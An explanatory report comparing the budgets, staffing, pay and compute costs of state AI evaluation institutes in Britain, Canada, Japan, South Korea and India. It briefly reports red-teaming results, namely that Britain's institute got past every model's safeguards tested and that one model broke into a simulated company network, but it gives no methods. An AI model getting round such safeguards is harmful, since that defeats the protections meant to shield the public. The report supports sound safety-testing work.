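# Cost, compute and talent constraints on middle powers' AI evaluation institutes

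## What the institutes do and what they are given to spend

An AI evaluation institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Most are called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build these models. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India all have an evaluation institute. The last four are middle powers, meaning states with real economic and scientific weight other than the United States and China. Whether Britain is a middle power is disputed, but it publishes the fullest figures and is the obvious benchmark.

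A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or will refuse to do. To test whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network, for example, testers build a practice network, give the model a goal and some software tools, let it try many times, and record how far it gets. To test safeguards, they pose as malicious users and see what it takes to get a forbidden answer. The British institute spent its first two years on tests in areas including cyber security, chemistry and biology. It found a way past the protections of every system it tried, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

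Britain and the United States launched the first two institutes in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Japan followed in early 2024, and South Korea announced its plans at a second summit, in Seoul, that May. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three jobs for such bodies: research, testing, and guidance for government and industry. The mix varies a good deal. Britain's institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and gives away its testing software, Inspect, according to the annual accounts of its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). Japan's has mostly written guides for companies, judging by the list of its work in AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). Both belong to an international network of ten members, which includes Canada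 and South Korea but not India.

An institute has to pay for staff to design and run the tests, and for compute, which includes both rented processors and paid use of the companies' models. It also needs secure systems to hold unreleased models and dangerous findings. It has to pay outside experts as well, because few civil servants can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. Some institutes also give grants to university researchers. Governments seldom publish a breakdown of spending on these uses, which is the main difficulty in comparing institutes.

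### Putting the budgets on one footing

Canada announced a five-year total, Japan's figures are supplements to a single year's budget, and India's are for a national programme in which safety is only one part. Annual averages are easy to calculate where a government has stated the number of years, but the other differences are harder to adjust for.

Budgets need to be converted at a fixed date, or a currency swing will look like a change in the budget. For the pound, this section uses 25 October 2026, when Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million, or $1.34 to the pound. For the yen, it uses the round rates in 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the Japanese institute. In April 2026, officials there used ¥200 to the pound and ¥150 to the dollar, which implies $1.33 to the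 pound, close to the October figure. The Canadian dollar's rate is less certain, so a range of 70 to 80 US cents is safer than a single rate. For the rupee, a round rate of 90 to the dollar is enough to show the scale. A ten percent error in any of these rates matters little when the budgets differ tenfold.

(Market rates suit some costs better than others. An institute in Delhi pays roughly the same dollar price as one in London for an hour on a rented processor, but its salaries are local. A converted budget therefore understates what a low-wage country can buy in staff time and is about right for what it can buy in compute.)

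Two further corrections matter more than the exchange rate. First, grants to outside researchers need their own column, because they support the science of AI safety but do not give a government testers it can assign to a new model at short notice. Second, announced funding is only promised, and the amount a finance ministry later records as spent, called outturn in British accounts, can be much lower.

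### Britain

According to the Japanese Cabinet Office, the British institute began with £100 million. The figure has no stated period, so it cannot be converted to a yearly average or compared directly with another country's annual budget.

Later figures are firmer. In its research spending plans of October 2025, DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26, then £60 million in each of the four years to 2029/30, or £240 million over those four years. In a footnote, the department ties the money to activity that would "maintain current operations". In practice the budget shrinks slightly, falling 9 percent in cash terms after the first year. At 2 percent inflation, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth less than £57 million in 2026/27 prices. The department also warned that its figures were a guide and might not match actual spending.

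The £240 million for the best-funded of the five institutes is still only about 0.4 percent of the £58.5 billion that its ministry, DSIT, plans to spend on research over the four years. In the same plans, DSIT allocates more than twice as much, £558 million, to the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards.

The squeeze ended when ministers promised the institute an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October 2026. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported the same sum on budget day, four days later. Neither source gives the period the money covers, which remains unconfirmed. If it falls within the four years that DSIT had already planned for, which end in March 2030, the total rises to £360 million and the average to £90 million a year, 36 percent more than the institute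 had in 2025/26. The yearly amounts could still be uneven, because the first of the four years was more than half over when the Chancellor spoke. If all of the new money goes to the last three, each of them will have £100 million. The average would fall below £90 million only if the money were spread over a longer period.

The institute's new money is easy to overstate because budget coverage lists it alongside other spending. Koopman listed the £120 million next to £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which is to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The same package had £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for cyber defence and £165 million for biosecurity. None of this goes to the institute, and including it would nearly quadruple the figure. The package also included up to £200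 million in model credits (free or prepaid use of a company's models) from OpenAI and Anthropic, but these go to a new biosecurity laboratory.

The AI Security Institute says it has more than £15 million in grant funding. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one of its schemes, which offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the maximum. In July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes also announced a joint research fund, the Alignment Project, worth £15 million, or about ¥3 billion in the Japanese Cabinet Office's conversion. It is unclear how far these figures overlap, and both partners could count the joint fund in their own totals. The amounts are modest. If Britain paid out a full £15 million over the four planned years, £225 million of the original £240 million would remain for everything else, or about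 £56 million a year.

### Canada

In Canada the same subtraction removes more than half of the budget. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute received an initial C$50 million over five years, about 2 percent of a C$2.4 billion package for AI (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). That averages C$10 million a year, or between £5 million and £6 million, before the subtraction.

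The institute has two streams of research, however, and the larger one sits outside government. It belongs to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that funds scientists at universities and at Canada's three national AI institutes. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, put the federal contribution to CIFAR's programme at C$27 million. The working is short:

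- C$50 million − C$27 million = C$23 million
- C$23 million ÷ 5 years = C$4.6 million a year

That is about £2.5 million a year, assuming CIFAR's money runs over the same five years as the rest. This is likely, though Brooks did not say what period it covers.

The C$10 million figure, which includes funding for CIFAR's AI safety researchers, is the better measure of what Canada spends on the science, but the wrong measure of its testing capacity. The government describes the CIFAR stream as "applied and investigator-led", so the scientists largely choose the questions and publish when the work is ready. A minister who needs to know within a fortnight whether a new model can write working malware cannot redirect a three-year grant to find out.

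Even the C$4.6 million is an upper limit on spending for in-house testing, and the actual amount is probably lower. The money also has to fund a dedicated office in the industry ministry that oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. It pays for projects at the National Research Council, the federal research agency, on government priorities such as cybersecurity, and only some of those projects will involve testing models.

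Canada's long-delayed national AI strategy of June 2026 included C$50 million for the institute, according to McLauchlan (2026), *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. McLauchlan listed the sum among the plan's fresh pledges and counted it towards more than C$200 million in commitments to the institute and its partners, which suggests that it is new money. But Ottawa had first announced the same amount in April 2024, and the report doesn't say what period the second sum covers or whether it is additional to the first. If it is additional and also runs for five years, the institute will have C$20 million a year while the two overlap. If it restates the old promise, the institute will still have C$10 million a year, which is the figure to use until the government publishes a schedule.

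### Japan

The Japanese institute's supplementary funding rose 23-fold in a year, from ¥380 million (about £1.9 million) in fiscal 2024 to ¥8.8 billion (£44 million) in fiscal 2025. A supplementary budget is a top-up that parliament passes during the fiscal year, which starts in April in Japan, as in Britain.

Both numbers appear in the same Cabinet Office (内閣府) plan, so it is easy to use the wrong one. Officials there compared the ¥380 million with Britain's initial £100 million and the US$10 million that the American institute had for 2024, and concluded that Japan's budget was overwhelmingly smaller. Japan's budget was indeed smaller, but the comparison sets one year's top-up against a British launch fund covering an unstated period. A few pages later, the plan gives the ¥8.8 billion figure. By that measure, Japan's funding for a single year is nearly three quarters of Britain's planned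 £60 million.

Japan's ¥8.8 billion overstates what it has to spend on testing, because the money also covers other work. Part of it is for a dedicated test environment and computing resources, methods of checking what models produce in Japanese, and a study of how to examine frontier models in advance. But it also pays for safety guidelines for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and for research on robots that work alongside people, which the institute commissions from AIST, a national industrial research body. The plan contains no breakdown, so outsiders cannot subtract the spending on other work, as they can for Canada.

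The other reason is that supplementary funding may not be repeated. In December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party asked for stable yearly grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, and in April 2026 officials were still studying the question. The plan's road map runs for three years, to fiscal 2028. Spread over that period, ¥8.8 billion would be ¥2.9 billion a year, or roughly £15 million. Unless further supplements follow, this is a fairer guide to a sustained budget than £44 million.

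An institute's budget can also understate what the state spends on it. The Japanese institute operates inside a larger public agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and some of its staff also hold posts at other bodies. When another organisation pays part of a salary, the institute's budget does not include that part.

### South Korea and India

There appears to be no published budget for South Korea's institute. It is part of ETRI, a large state-funded research body for electronics and telecommunications, and its costs are included in ETRI's. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* covers the main AI items in the science ministry's plan for 2027, which total about ₩9.4 trillion, and the safety institute is not among them. The smallest new project on the list costs ₩55 billion, or about US$40 million at 1,400 won to the dollar. An institute the size of Canada's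 would be far too small to appear there, so the omission is not evidence that the government has cut or neglected the Korean institute. A Korean figure would have to come from ETRI's internal accounts.

India has plenty of budget figures, but they cover the whole IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that spends mainly on computing power and home-grown models. The institute comes under the mission's "safe and trusted AI" part. According to Takshashila's *India AI Mission*, a budget note from an Indian think tank, the mission has about ₹10,300 crore (₹103 billion) over five years. That is ₹2,060 crore a year, or around £170 million, which on paper is far more than the budget of any institute in this comparison.

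The mission has spent money far more slowly than the announcement implied. In 2024-25 the whole mission spent ₹19.24 crore, less than 1 percent of the yearly average. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025-26, later revised that to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026-27. If the five years began in 2024-25 and the latest estimates for the other two years hold, the mission will have spent about ₹1,819 crore after three years, under 18 percent of the total, and would have to spend the remaining 82 percent in the last two.

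None of these figures is for the safety institute alone. Takshashila's analysts reckoned that subsidies for computing power take over 40 percent of the mission's allocation and much of the spending so far, and that the other parts seemed to be getting little attention. According to the 2024-25 accounts, the mission spent ₹19.24 crore (about £1.6 million) in total that year, which caps what it could have spent on safety. For later years, safety funding can only be estimated as a share of the five-year total. Each tenth of a percent of that total is worth about ₹2 crore (US$230,000) a year, so safety would need between 3 and 3.5 percent of the mission's allocation to match Canada's C$10 million. An allocation is only permission to spend, and the mission's record so far is a reason to discount any Indian safety budget heavily until actual expenditure is reported.

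The sterling equivalents below use the rates given earlier. Sums for the same country overlap and do not add up to a total.

| Country | Sum | Period | Yearly average | What it covers | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m | 2025/26 | £66m | The institute, grants not separated | October 2025 |
| Britain | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m | The institute, at its existing level of activity | October 2025 |
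| Britain, with the new £120m | £360m | The same four years, if the new money falls within them | £90m | The institute, grants not separated | October 2025 and October 2026 |
| Canada | C$50m | Five years | C$10m (£5m to £6m) | Central office, National Research Council projects, CIFAR research | November 2024 |
| Canada, without CIFAR | C$23m | Five years | C$4.6m (about £2.5m) | Central office and National Research Council projects | November 2024 |
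| Canada, 2026 strategy | C$50m | Not stated | Unknown | The institute; possibly the 2024 money again | June 2026 |
| Japan | ¥380m | Fiscal 2024 supplement | ¥380m (£1.9m) | The institute | April 2026 |
| Japan | ¥8.8bn | Fiscal 2025 supplement | ¥8.8bn (£44m) in one year; ¥2.9bn (£15m) over three | Test environment, evaluation methods, guidelines, commissioned robot research | April 2026 |
| South Korea | No separate figure | – | – | Costs fall within ETRI | 2026 |
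| India, whole mission | About ₹10,300 crore | Five years | ₹2,060 crore (about £170m) | All parts of the IndiaAI Mission; ₹19.24 crore spent in 2024-25 | Undated, covers the 2026-27 budget |
| India, safety institute | No separate figure | – | – | Falls under "safe and trusted AI" | – |

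## Hiring and keeping evaluators against competition from AI companies

A testing team needs machine-learning engineers to run and adapt the models, software engineers to build the practice networks and maintain the tests, and specialists in cyber security or biology to judge whether a result would help a real attacker. It also needs someone with statistical training to decide how many attempts make a fair trial, what to compare the score with, and whether a gap between two models is more than luck. In the chemical and biological team at Britain's AI Security Institute, virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists work beside the programmers, according to the institute's summer 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*.

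The hardest posts to fill are those that combine these skills. For that one job, the institute wanted someone who had hands-on experience with protein-design or similar models, could write robust Python code, and knew enough molecular biology to tell whether a model's output makes scientific sense. Few people have all three skills, and AI companies want them too, because the companies run much the same tests on their own products. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* works on a team that tracks catastrophic risks from new models. Its *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* will help attack the company's own safeguards to find gaps. For its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* post, OpenAI asks for no earlier safety work, so it is competing for good machine-learning engineers in general.

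Private evaluators recruit from the same pool. The best known is METR, a non-profit in California that tests models from the leading companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview, METR has 35 staff and Barnes can raise the money for the much larger team she would like, many times its current size, but cannot find the people.

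### How many people the institutes have

In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) reported that the Japanese institute had 31 staff, some of them shared with other bodies, and that the British institute had about 200 or more, with a target of 300. It classed 90 of the British staff as experts. If "experts" means technical staff, more than half of the British institute's staff do something other than testing.

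Japan's staff total also includes people who aren't mainly testers, so the gap in testers could be wider or narrower than the totals suggest. The Japanese institute has seven teams, and only two of them, technology and security, have testing as a main task. AISI Japan reported 35 staff, 20 of them full-time, in its December 2025 recruitment guide. The figure had dropped to 31 by April, though this may only reflect a different way of counting.

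Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported in December that a draft government strategy called for Japan's AI safety institute to double its staff "immediately". A week later the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for 200 people, the size of the British institute. Officials then drew up a road map for 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half the prime minister's target.

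Starting in February 2026, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend the institute a total of 13 people for one or two years each. If all 13 came, the institute would have 44 staff and still need to recruit 16 more to reach 60. The 13 would also add little testing capacity, because only three were to work on AI security and national security. Five were to work on guidelines, data quality and certification for sectors such as health care and finance, and three on administration. The April count of 31 seems to be the latest published, so it is unclear whether Japan has doubled the institute's staff even once, with under four months of the fiscal year left.

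South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 with eight people on loan from its parent, ETRI. Asia Business Daily reported plans for 18 staff by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, but there is no later count to confirm whether the institute reached either number. The American institute also had about 30 staff in 2024, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office, so a staff of that size is not unusually small. Canada and India do not seem to publish headcounts for their institutes.

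### What a salary buys

The British institute's salaries are unusual for a civil service. At the top level, a technical allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605, bringing the total to £145,000. But in mid-2026 the lowest salary for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a safety research post in the same city, was £260,000, 79 percent more than the institute's highest.

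Smaller institutes publish little about pay, and AISI Japan's recruitment guide has no salary figures. The closest published comparison is from the Alan Turing Institute, a British national centre for AI and data science. It is not an evaluation institute, but it recruits people with similar training. In June 2026 it offered £70,179 to £85,000 for a two-year post that required security vetting.

| Employer and post | Advertised yearly pay | In pounds, at $1.34 |
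|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, research scientist, London | £65,000–£145,000 | £65,000–£145,000 |
| The Alan Turing Institute, two-year post | £70,179–£85,000 | £70,179–£85,000 |
| METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), Berkeley | $285,548–$503,116 | £213,000–£375,000 |
| OpenAI, safety researcher, San Francisco | $380,000–$500,000, plus equity | £284,000–£373,000 |
| Anthropic, safety researcher, London | £260,000–£370,000 | £260,000–£370,000 |

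Total pay on the British scale also seems not to have risen. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an undated and evidently older advertisement for the same institute, lists a base salary of £35,720 for the lowest grade. The base for that grade is now £39,850, but the allowance has shrunk by the same amount, so the total is still £65,000 to £75,000.

The example below shows what the gap means for a small institute with a budget of £5 million a year, a little below Canada's C$10 million. In this example, half of the budget goes on evaluators and the rest on compute, secure systems and outside experts. The civil-service column uses the midpoint of the salary range for the British institute's third-highest grade, and the company column uses the midpoint of Anthropic's London range.

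| Yearly cost of one evaluator | Civil-service pay | Company pay |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £110,000 | £315,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | £17,851 | £17,851 |
| Employer's national insurance | £15,750 | £46,500 |
| Overheads | £33,000 | £33,000 |
| Total | £176,601 | £412,351 |
| Evaluators for £2.5 million | 14 | 6 |

The pension contribution is 28.97 percent of a base salary of £61,620. It is the same in both columns on the assumption that the state would match company pay by raising the allowance, which doesn't count towards the pension. National insurance, a payroll tax, is 15 percent of pay above £5,000. The overheads cover offices, equipment, vetting and support staff, and are a guess at 30 percent of the civil-service salary. They are also the same in both columns, because paying an evaluator more doesn't raise these costs. If overheads were £55,000 instead, the institute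 could afford 12 evaluators at civil-service pay or 5 at company pay.

Canada has about £2.5 million a year left after CIFAR's share, so it could employ 14 such people only if it spent nothing on anything else. Britain could not match company pay for all its experts either. At these rates, its 90 experts would cost about £16 million a year on civil-service pay, roughly a quarter of the £60 million planned, and £37 million, or 62 percent, on company pay. Britain could match company pay for a handful of people if the rest of the staff accepted the difference.

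Advertised pay exaggerates the competition in one respect, because most evaluators do not have an offer from an AI company. Anthropic describes its London hiring as opportunistic, gives priority to San Francisco, and warns applicants that they may not hear back unless they are an unusually strong fit. A good engineer who wants to stay in Ottawa or Seoul may have fewer alternatives than the table suggests.

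### Ways round the pay gap

The most direct remedy is to pay evaluators outside the standard pay scale. Britain does this with a technical allowance, since its institute's research posts are outside the usual pay framework for the government's digital staff. In 2024, South Korea instead allowed state-funded research institutes to spend their technology royalties on salaries. This effectively removed the cap on researchers' pay, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. ETRI had earned ₩101.2 billion in royalties over three years, or about $24 million a year.

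Lifting a cap does not supply the money, though. Royalties vary from year to year, and the safety institute presumably has to compete for them with the rest of ETRI. One of the best-paid heads of a Korean state institute earned ₩300 million, half the ₩600 million that the chief executive of Naver, a large internet company, earned before bonuses. ETRI's president had named Ha Jung-woo, a Naver research head, as a candidate to run the new institute, but it opened under Kim Myung-joo.

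Other governments are considering the same remedy. In Japan, a ruling-party committee asked in December 2025 for the country's AI institute to be allowed to pay specialists more than civil servants. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an institute, and *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) links pay and flexibility to the case for making it a GmbH, a limited company.

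Japan relies heavily on secondments, temporary postings of people who remain employees of another organisation. These give an institute access to people it could not hire outright. The institute's host agency pays the lending company according to the agency's own scale, and the company covers any difference in salary. Most secondees work full-time, with a day back at their employer each month, but specialists with rare skills can come for two or three days a week.

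The Japanese institute gets only part of its leaders' attention. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurer Sompo, and one of its two deputy directors runs another centre in the host agency. Staff seconded from ministries leave after a year or two, about when they have learned the work. By contrast, the British institute expects its researchers to work at least nine days a fortnight, and an older advertisement for a cyber role asked for a commitment of at least 24 months.

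Companies that lend staff also want something in return. AISI Japan offers them current information, within the limits of confidentiality, and a chance to propose what the institute should build. They can still bid for its contracts, except on projects in which their own employees are directly involved. That restriction is probably tolerable when the borrowed staff write guidelines, but it would be far from sufficient if a developer's employee were testing a rival's unreleased model.

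Fellowships bring in younger researchers for a fixed term, before they have company salaries to give up. But companies recruit at this stage too. Anthropic pays its fellows in London £2,310 a week, equivalent to about £120,000 a year, which is more than the British institute pays at the grade in the calculation above. It also provides about $15,000 a month for compute. More than 80 percent of its earlier fellows produced papers. A public fellowship with a modest stipend could easily train people for the companies unless it leads to a permanent post.

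University chairs suit senior scientists who would not give up teaching and publishing for a government job. But the institute cannot redirect their work at short notice, as with Canada's CIFAR researchers.

A government can extend the same idea to a whole institute. In a hub-and-spoke network, a small central office delegates technical work to universities, national laboratories and companies. South Korea launched its institute with a consortium of 24 companies and other organisations, and Japan's has partnership agreements with national research bodies. The central office needs few staff of its own because it can draw on its partners' staff. The arrangement fails when the central office has no authority over its partners. In April 2026, Japanese officials concluded that their institute had not managed to direct the national laboratories and was merely using their results. For example, one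 laboratory built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and the institute passed it to other countries under its own name. A grant agreement that reserves some of a laboratory's time for urgent tests would help, but the central office would still need a few people good enough to judge the work.

An institute can also buy tests from a private evaluator. This makes sense for a rare skill that it needs only a few weeks a year. The Japanese institute has already paid NEC and others to build an automated tool that checks models for harmful output. But contracting out does not spare an institute from AI company salaries for long, because the evaluator's fees have to cover its own staff's pay. METR, for example, offers base pay "competitive with top AI labs". It also has more requests from governments, companies and religious groups than it can handle, so a small state may have to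 wait. An evaluator that depends on good relations with developers for access to their models also has its own conflict of interest.

### Whether mission and access make up for lower pay

The British institute's recruiters promote the job by emphasising influence, through direct lines to the prime minister's office, and access to several frontier models before their release. Some evidence suggests that this works. The institute has recruited about 90 experts on salaries far below the companies', including former employees of Google and OpenAI, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office.

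Moves to METR are weaker evidence of who would accept a civil-service salary, because METR's pay is close to Anthropic's. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described leaving the company for METR out of fear that the race between developers was putting society at risk. METR's vacancies also suggest that high pay and a strong mission may not be enough when so few people have the skills.

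Moves from institutes to companies are harder to trace, because neither side has much reason to announce them. In Britain's most prominent recent case, the institute lost a full-time technical leader, though not to a company. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, gave up the full-time post in September 2026 for personal reasons and became its part-time vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Without published figures on staff turnover, outsiders cannot tell whether the British offer keeps people as well as it attracts them.

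An institute without early access to new models can appeal to public service, but it has less to offer researchers who want to study those models, because they will see them sooner at a company or in London. This may explain why Japan's institute has grown slowly, but a shortage of money would explain it just as well. Such an institute will probably do better by recruiting people who already have reasons to stay in the country and by choosing work that needs no developer's permission, such as tests in Japanese or Korean, or tests of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

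## Working out the compute an evaluation needs and obtaining it

An institute's computing bill depends mainly on whether it can get a copy of the model. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, do not release the parameters, so testers use the model through an API and pay according to how much text it processes and generates. An open-weight model is free to download, but the institute needs processors to run it. Research that retrains a model or inspects its internal workings also requires the parameters, and retraining can take many times more processors than testing.

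This limits what a national programme for graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual AI processors, can do for an institute. Providers rent GPUs by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one GPU. Subsidising GPU-hours makes it cheaper to test open-weight models and do research on them, but it does not pay for closed models, which include most frontier models. An institute still needs money or credits to use those through an API, however many free GPU-hours it has.

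### Paying for a closed model by the token

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text that averages a little less than an English word. The cost of a test is:

cost = tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token

Companies charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, so an institute has to work out the last two terms separately for each. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). An institute might ask each of 200 biology questions ten times, allowing 1,000 tokens for the question and 5,000 for the answer. Each run would cost 0.8 cents for reading and 20 cents for writing, and all 2,000 runs would cost $416.

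Tests in which a model works by itself for hours cost far more because the testing software typically sends the model the whole record of its work at each step, so the model rereads the same text. If that record averages 200,000 tokens over 500 steps, the model reads 100 million tokens, which would cost $800 at full price. OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million tokens for text it has recently processed and stored, which lowers the cost to about $40. A tester who forgets to set up this discount can pay twenty times as much for reading.

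The independent tester Artificial Analysis spent $3,013.30 running its set of nine tests on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to its *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. About 70 percent of that, $2,100, paid for the 42 million tokens the model wrote, at $50 per million.

### How many repeats are enough

The same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of how often it succeeds. If the model's true success rate is p, the rate measured over n independent runs has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(p(1−p)/n). At a true success rate of 50 percent, this is 16 percentage points with 10 runs and 5 points with 100. As a rule of thumb, the true rate lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so five successes in ten runs could come from a model that succeeds between about 20 and 80 percent of the time.

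Comparing two models takes more runs, because both measurements contain chance errors. Testers need about 200 runs of each model to be reasonably confident that a ten-point gap near 50 percent is real.

The formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero when every run succeeds or every run fails. After a perfect score, it is better to estimate how low the true success rate could be. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12 of 12 runs, so a perfect score from 12 runs is good evidence of a high success rate but not of a perfect one. Repeated runs on one practice network also don't show how a model would do on a different one. To measure that, the institute needs more tasks, which cost much more than repeats.

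### What the hardest British cyber test cost

In December 2026 Britain's institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With its safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

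All 12 runs succeeded, so $168 is also the median cost per run. This figure appears to cover only the model's API use, though Constantin said so only for the fastest run, which cost an estimated $50. If so, servers for the practice network and staff time would be extra, and 50 runs would cost $8,400 (about £6,300) in API use, less than two weeks of one evaluator's time at the civil-service cost calculated in the previous section.

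A careful budget would be higher, because a median doesn't show how expensive the occasional very long run can be. Older models can also cost more to test than newer ones. GPT-6 Astra's median was $429, so 50 runs would cost $21,450. Its tokens cost 25 percent more than its successor's, but this explains only a small part of the difference. The rest presumably reflects its longer runs of 42.6 hours. A model that keeps failing can run until the testers stop it. The safest method is to set a spending limit for each run and multiply it by the number of runs. With a limit of $500, 50 runs cannot cost more than $25,000.

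Building the test probably cost more than running it. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The institute worked with SpecterOps, a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The size of the team is not public, but each evaluator working on it full-time for five months would have cost about £74,000, nearly twelve times as much as the 50 runs. The test also became outdated much sooner than the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected. Once every new model can break into a network, the institute can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous and has to build another.

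### Renting processors for an open-weight model

The size of an open-weight model determines how many graphics processors (GPUs) an institute needs to run it. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory. An Nvidia H100, a common high-end GPU, has 80 GB, so holding the parameters alone takes at least 13. In practice an institute would rent 16, because providers usually supply them in machines of eight and the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Running 16 GPUs for 30 days uses 11,520 GPU-hours.

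The Indian government sets its GPU prices by auction. The lowest bid for an H100 was about ₹140 an hour, and the average for all GPU types was nearly ₹115, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users can get a subsidy of up to 40 percent. The physicist Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, put the subsidised rate at about ₹65 an hour, which is close to the average bid minus 40 percent. A 40 percent subsidy would bring the lowest H100 bid down to about ₹84.

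Commercial prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract. Indian officials say only that they have to be higher than the auction prices. The table uses an assumed rate of $3 an hour, and each $1 difference in the hourly rate changes the monthly bill by $11,520.

| Price basis | Rate per GPU-hour | 16 H100s for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI, lowest bid | ₹140 ($1.56) | ₹1.61 million ($17,920) |
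| IndiaAI, with the full 40 percent subsidy | ₹84 ($0.93) | ₹0.97 million ($10,752) |
| Commercial, assumed | $3 | $34,560 |

The rental costs the same however little the institute uses the model, unlike an API bill. At the assumed commercial rate, 50 runs in a month would cost $691 each. If the machines could handle 20 runs at a time and each took 15 hours, the institute could complete 960 runs in the month at $36 each. The institute should therefore have its tests ready before the rental starts, and rent for a week rather than a month if that is all it needs.

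Processors with more memory can also be cheaper overall. AMD's MI300X has 192 GB, so eight of them would hold the same model with room to spare. An Indian official gave ₹168 an hour as an example of the auction price for one MI300X. At that rate, eight would cost ₹0.97 million a month before any subsidy, 40 percent less than the H100s. However, engineers may have to adapt software written for Nvidia's processors. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would also save money by halving the memory needed, but the compressed model may behave differently from the one the public downloads.

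Research projects vary much more in how much compute they need. Standard training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory for every parameter, so fully retraining the trillion-parameter model would take at least 200 H100s. Adjusting only a small set of added parameters takes far fewer. A researcher studying how models represent deception, for example, can often start with a ten-billion-parameter model, which fits on one processor.

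### The IndiaAI compute portal

India has the most openly documented scheme of this kind. Indian users can rent processors from private cloud companies at the auction prices through the IndiaAI Mission's compute portal, a government website.

Digital India, a government programme, says the portal offers more than 38,000 GPUs. At launch, the range included Nvidia's H100 and H200, smaller Nvidia models, and processors from AMD, Intel and Amazon, according to Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India’s AI Ambitions*. The first round of bidding brought in 12,896 H100s. To run the trillion-parameter model, an institute would need about one in every 800 of those H100s.

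Startups, small businesses, universities, researchers, governments and public agencies may all apply, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*. The safety institute and the universities it works with should therefore qualify. An applicant goes through these steps:

1. Log in with a government digital identity and submit documents that prove eligibility.
2. Wait for officials to verify the account.
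3. Choose processors from the rate list, draw up a draft bill and request a subsidy.
4. Wait for approval, then use the processors at the chosen provider.

The portal automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours a month, and a committee reviews larger ones, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). Thirteen days on 16 processors is long enough for a serious first test of a new model and takes 4,992 GPU-hours, so it would be approved automatically. A full month on the same processors would take more than twice the limit and go to the committee.

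The subsidy is less generous for testing than for building models. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that companies building large general-purpose models can have the whole cost covered. Other work, including running a finished model, gets a 40 percent subsidy. An evaluator would thus pay 60 percent of the price to test a model that its developer had trained for free. At these prices, the difference is only about $11,000 a month, which is not much of an obstacle.

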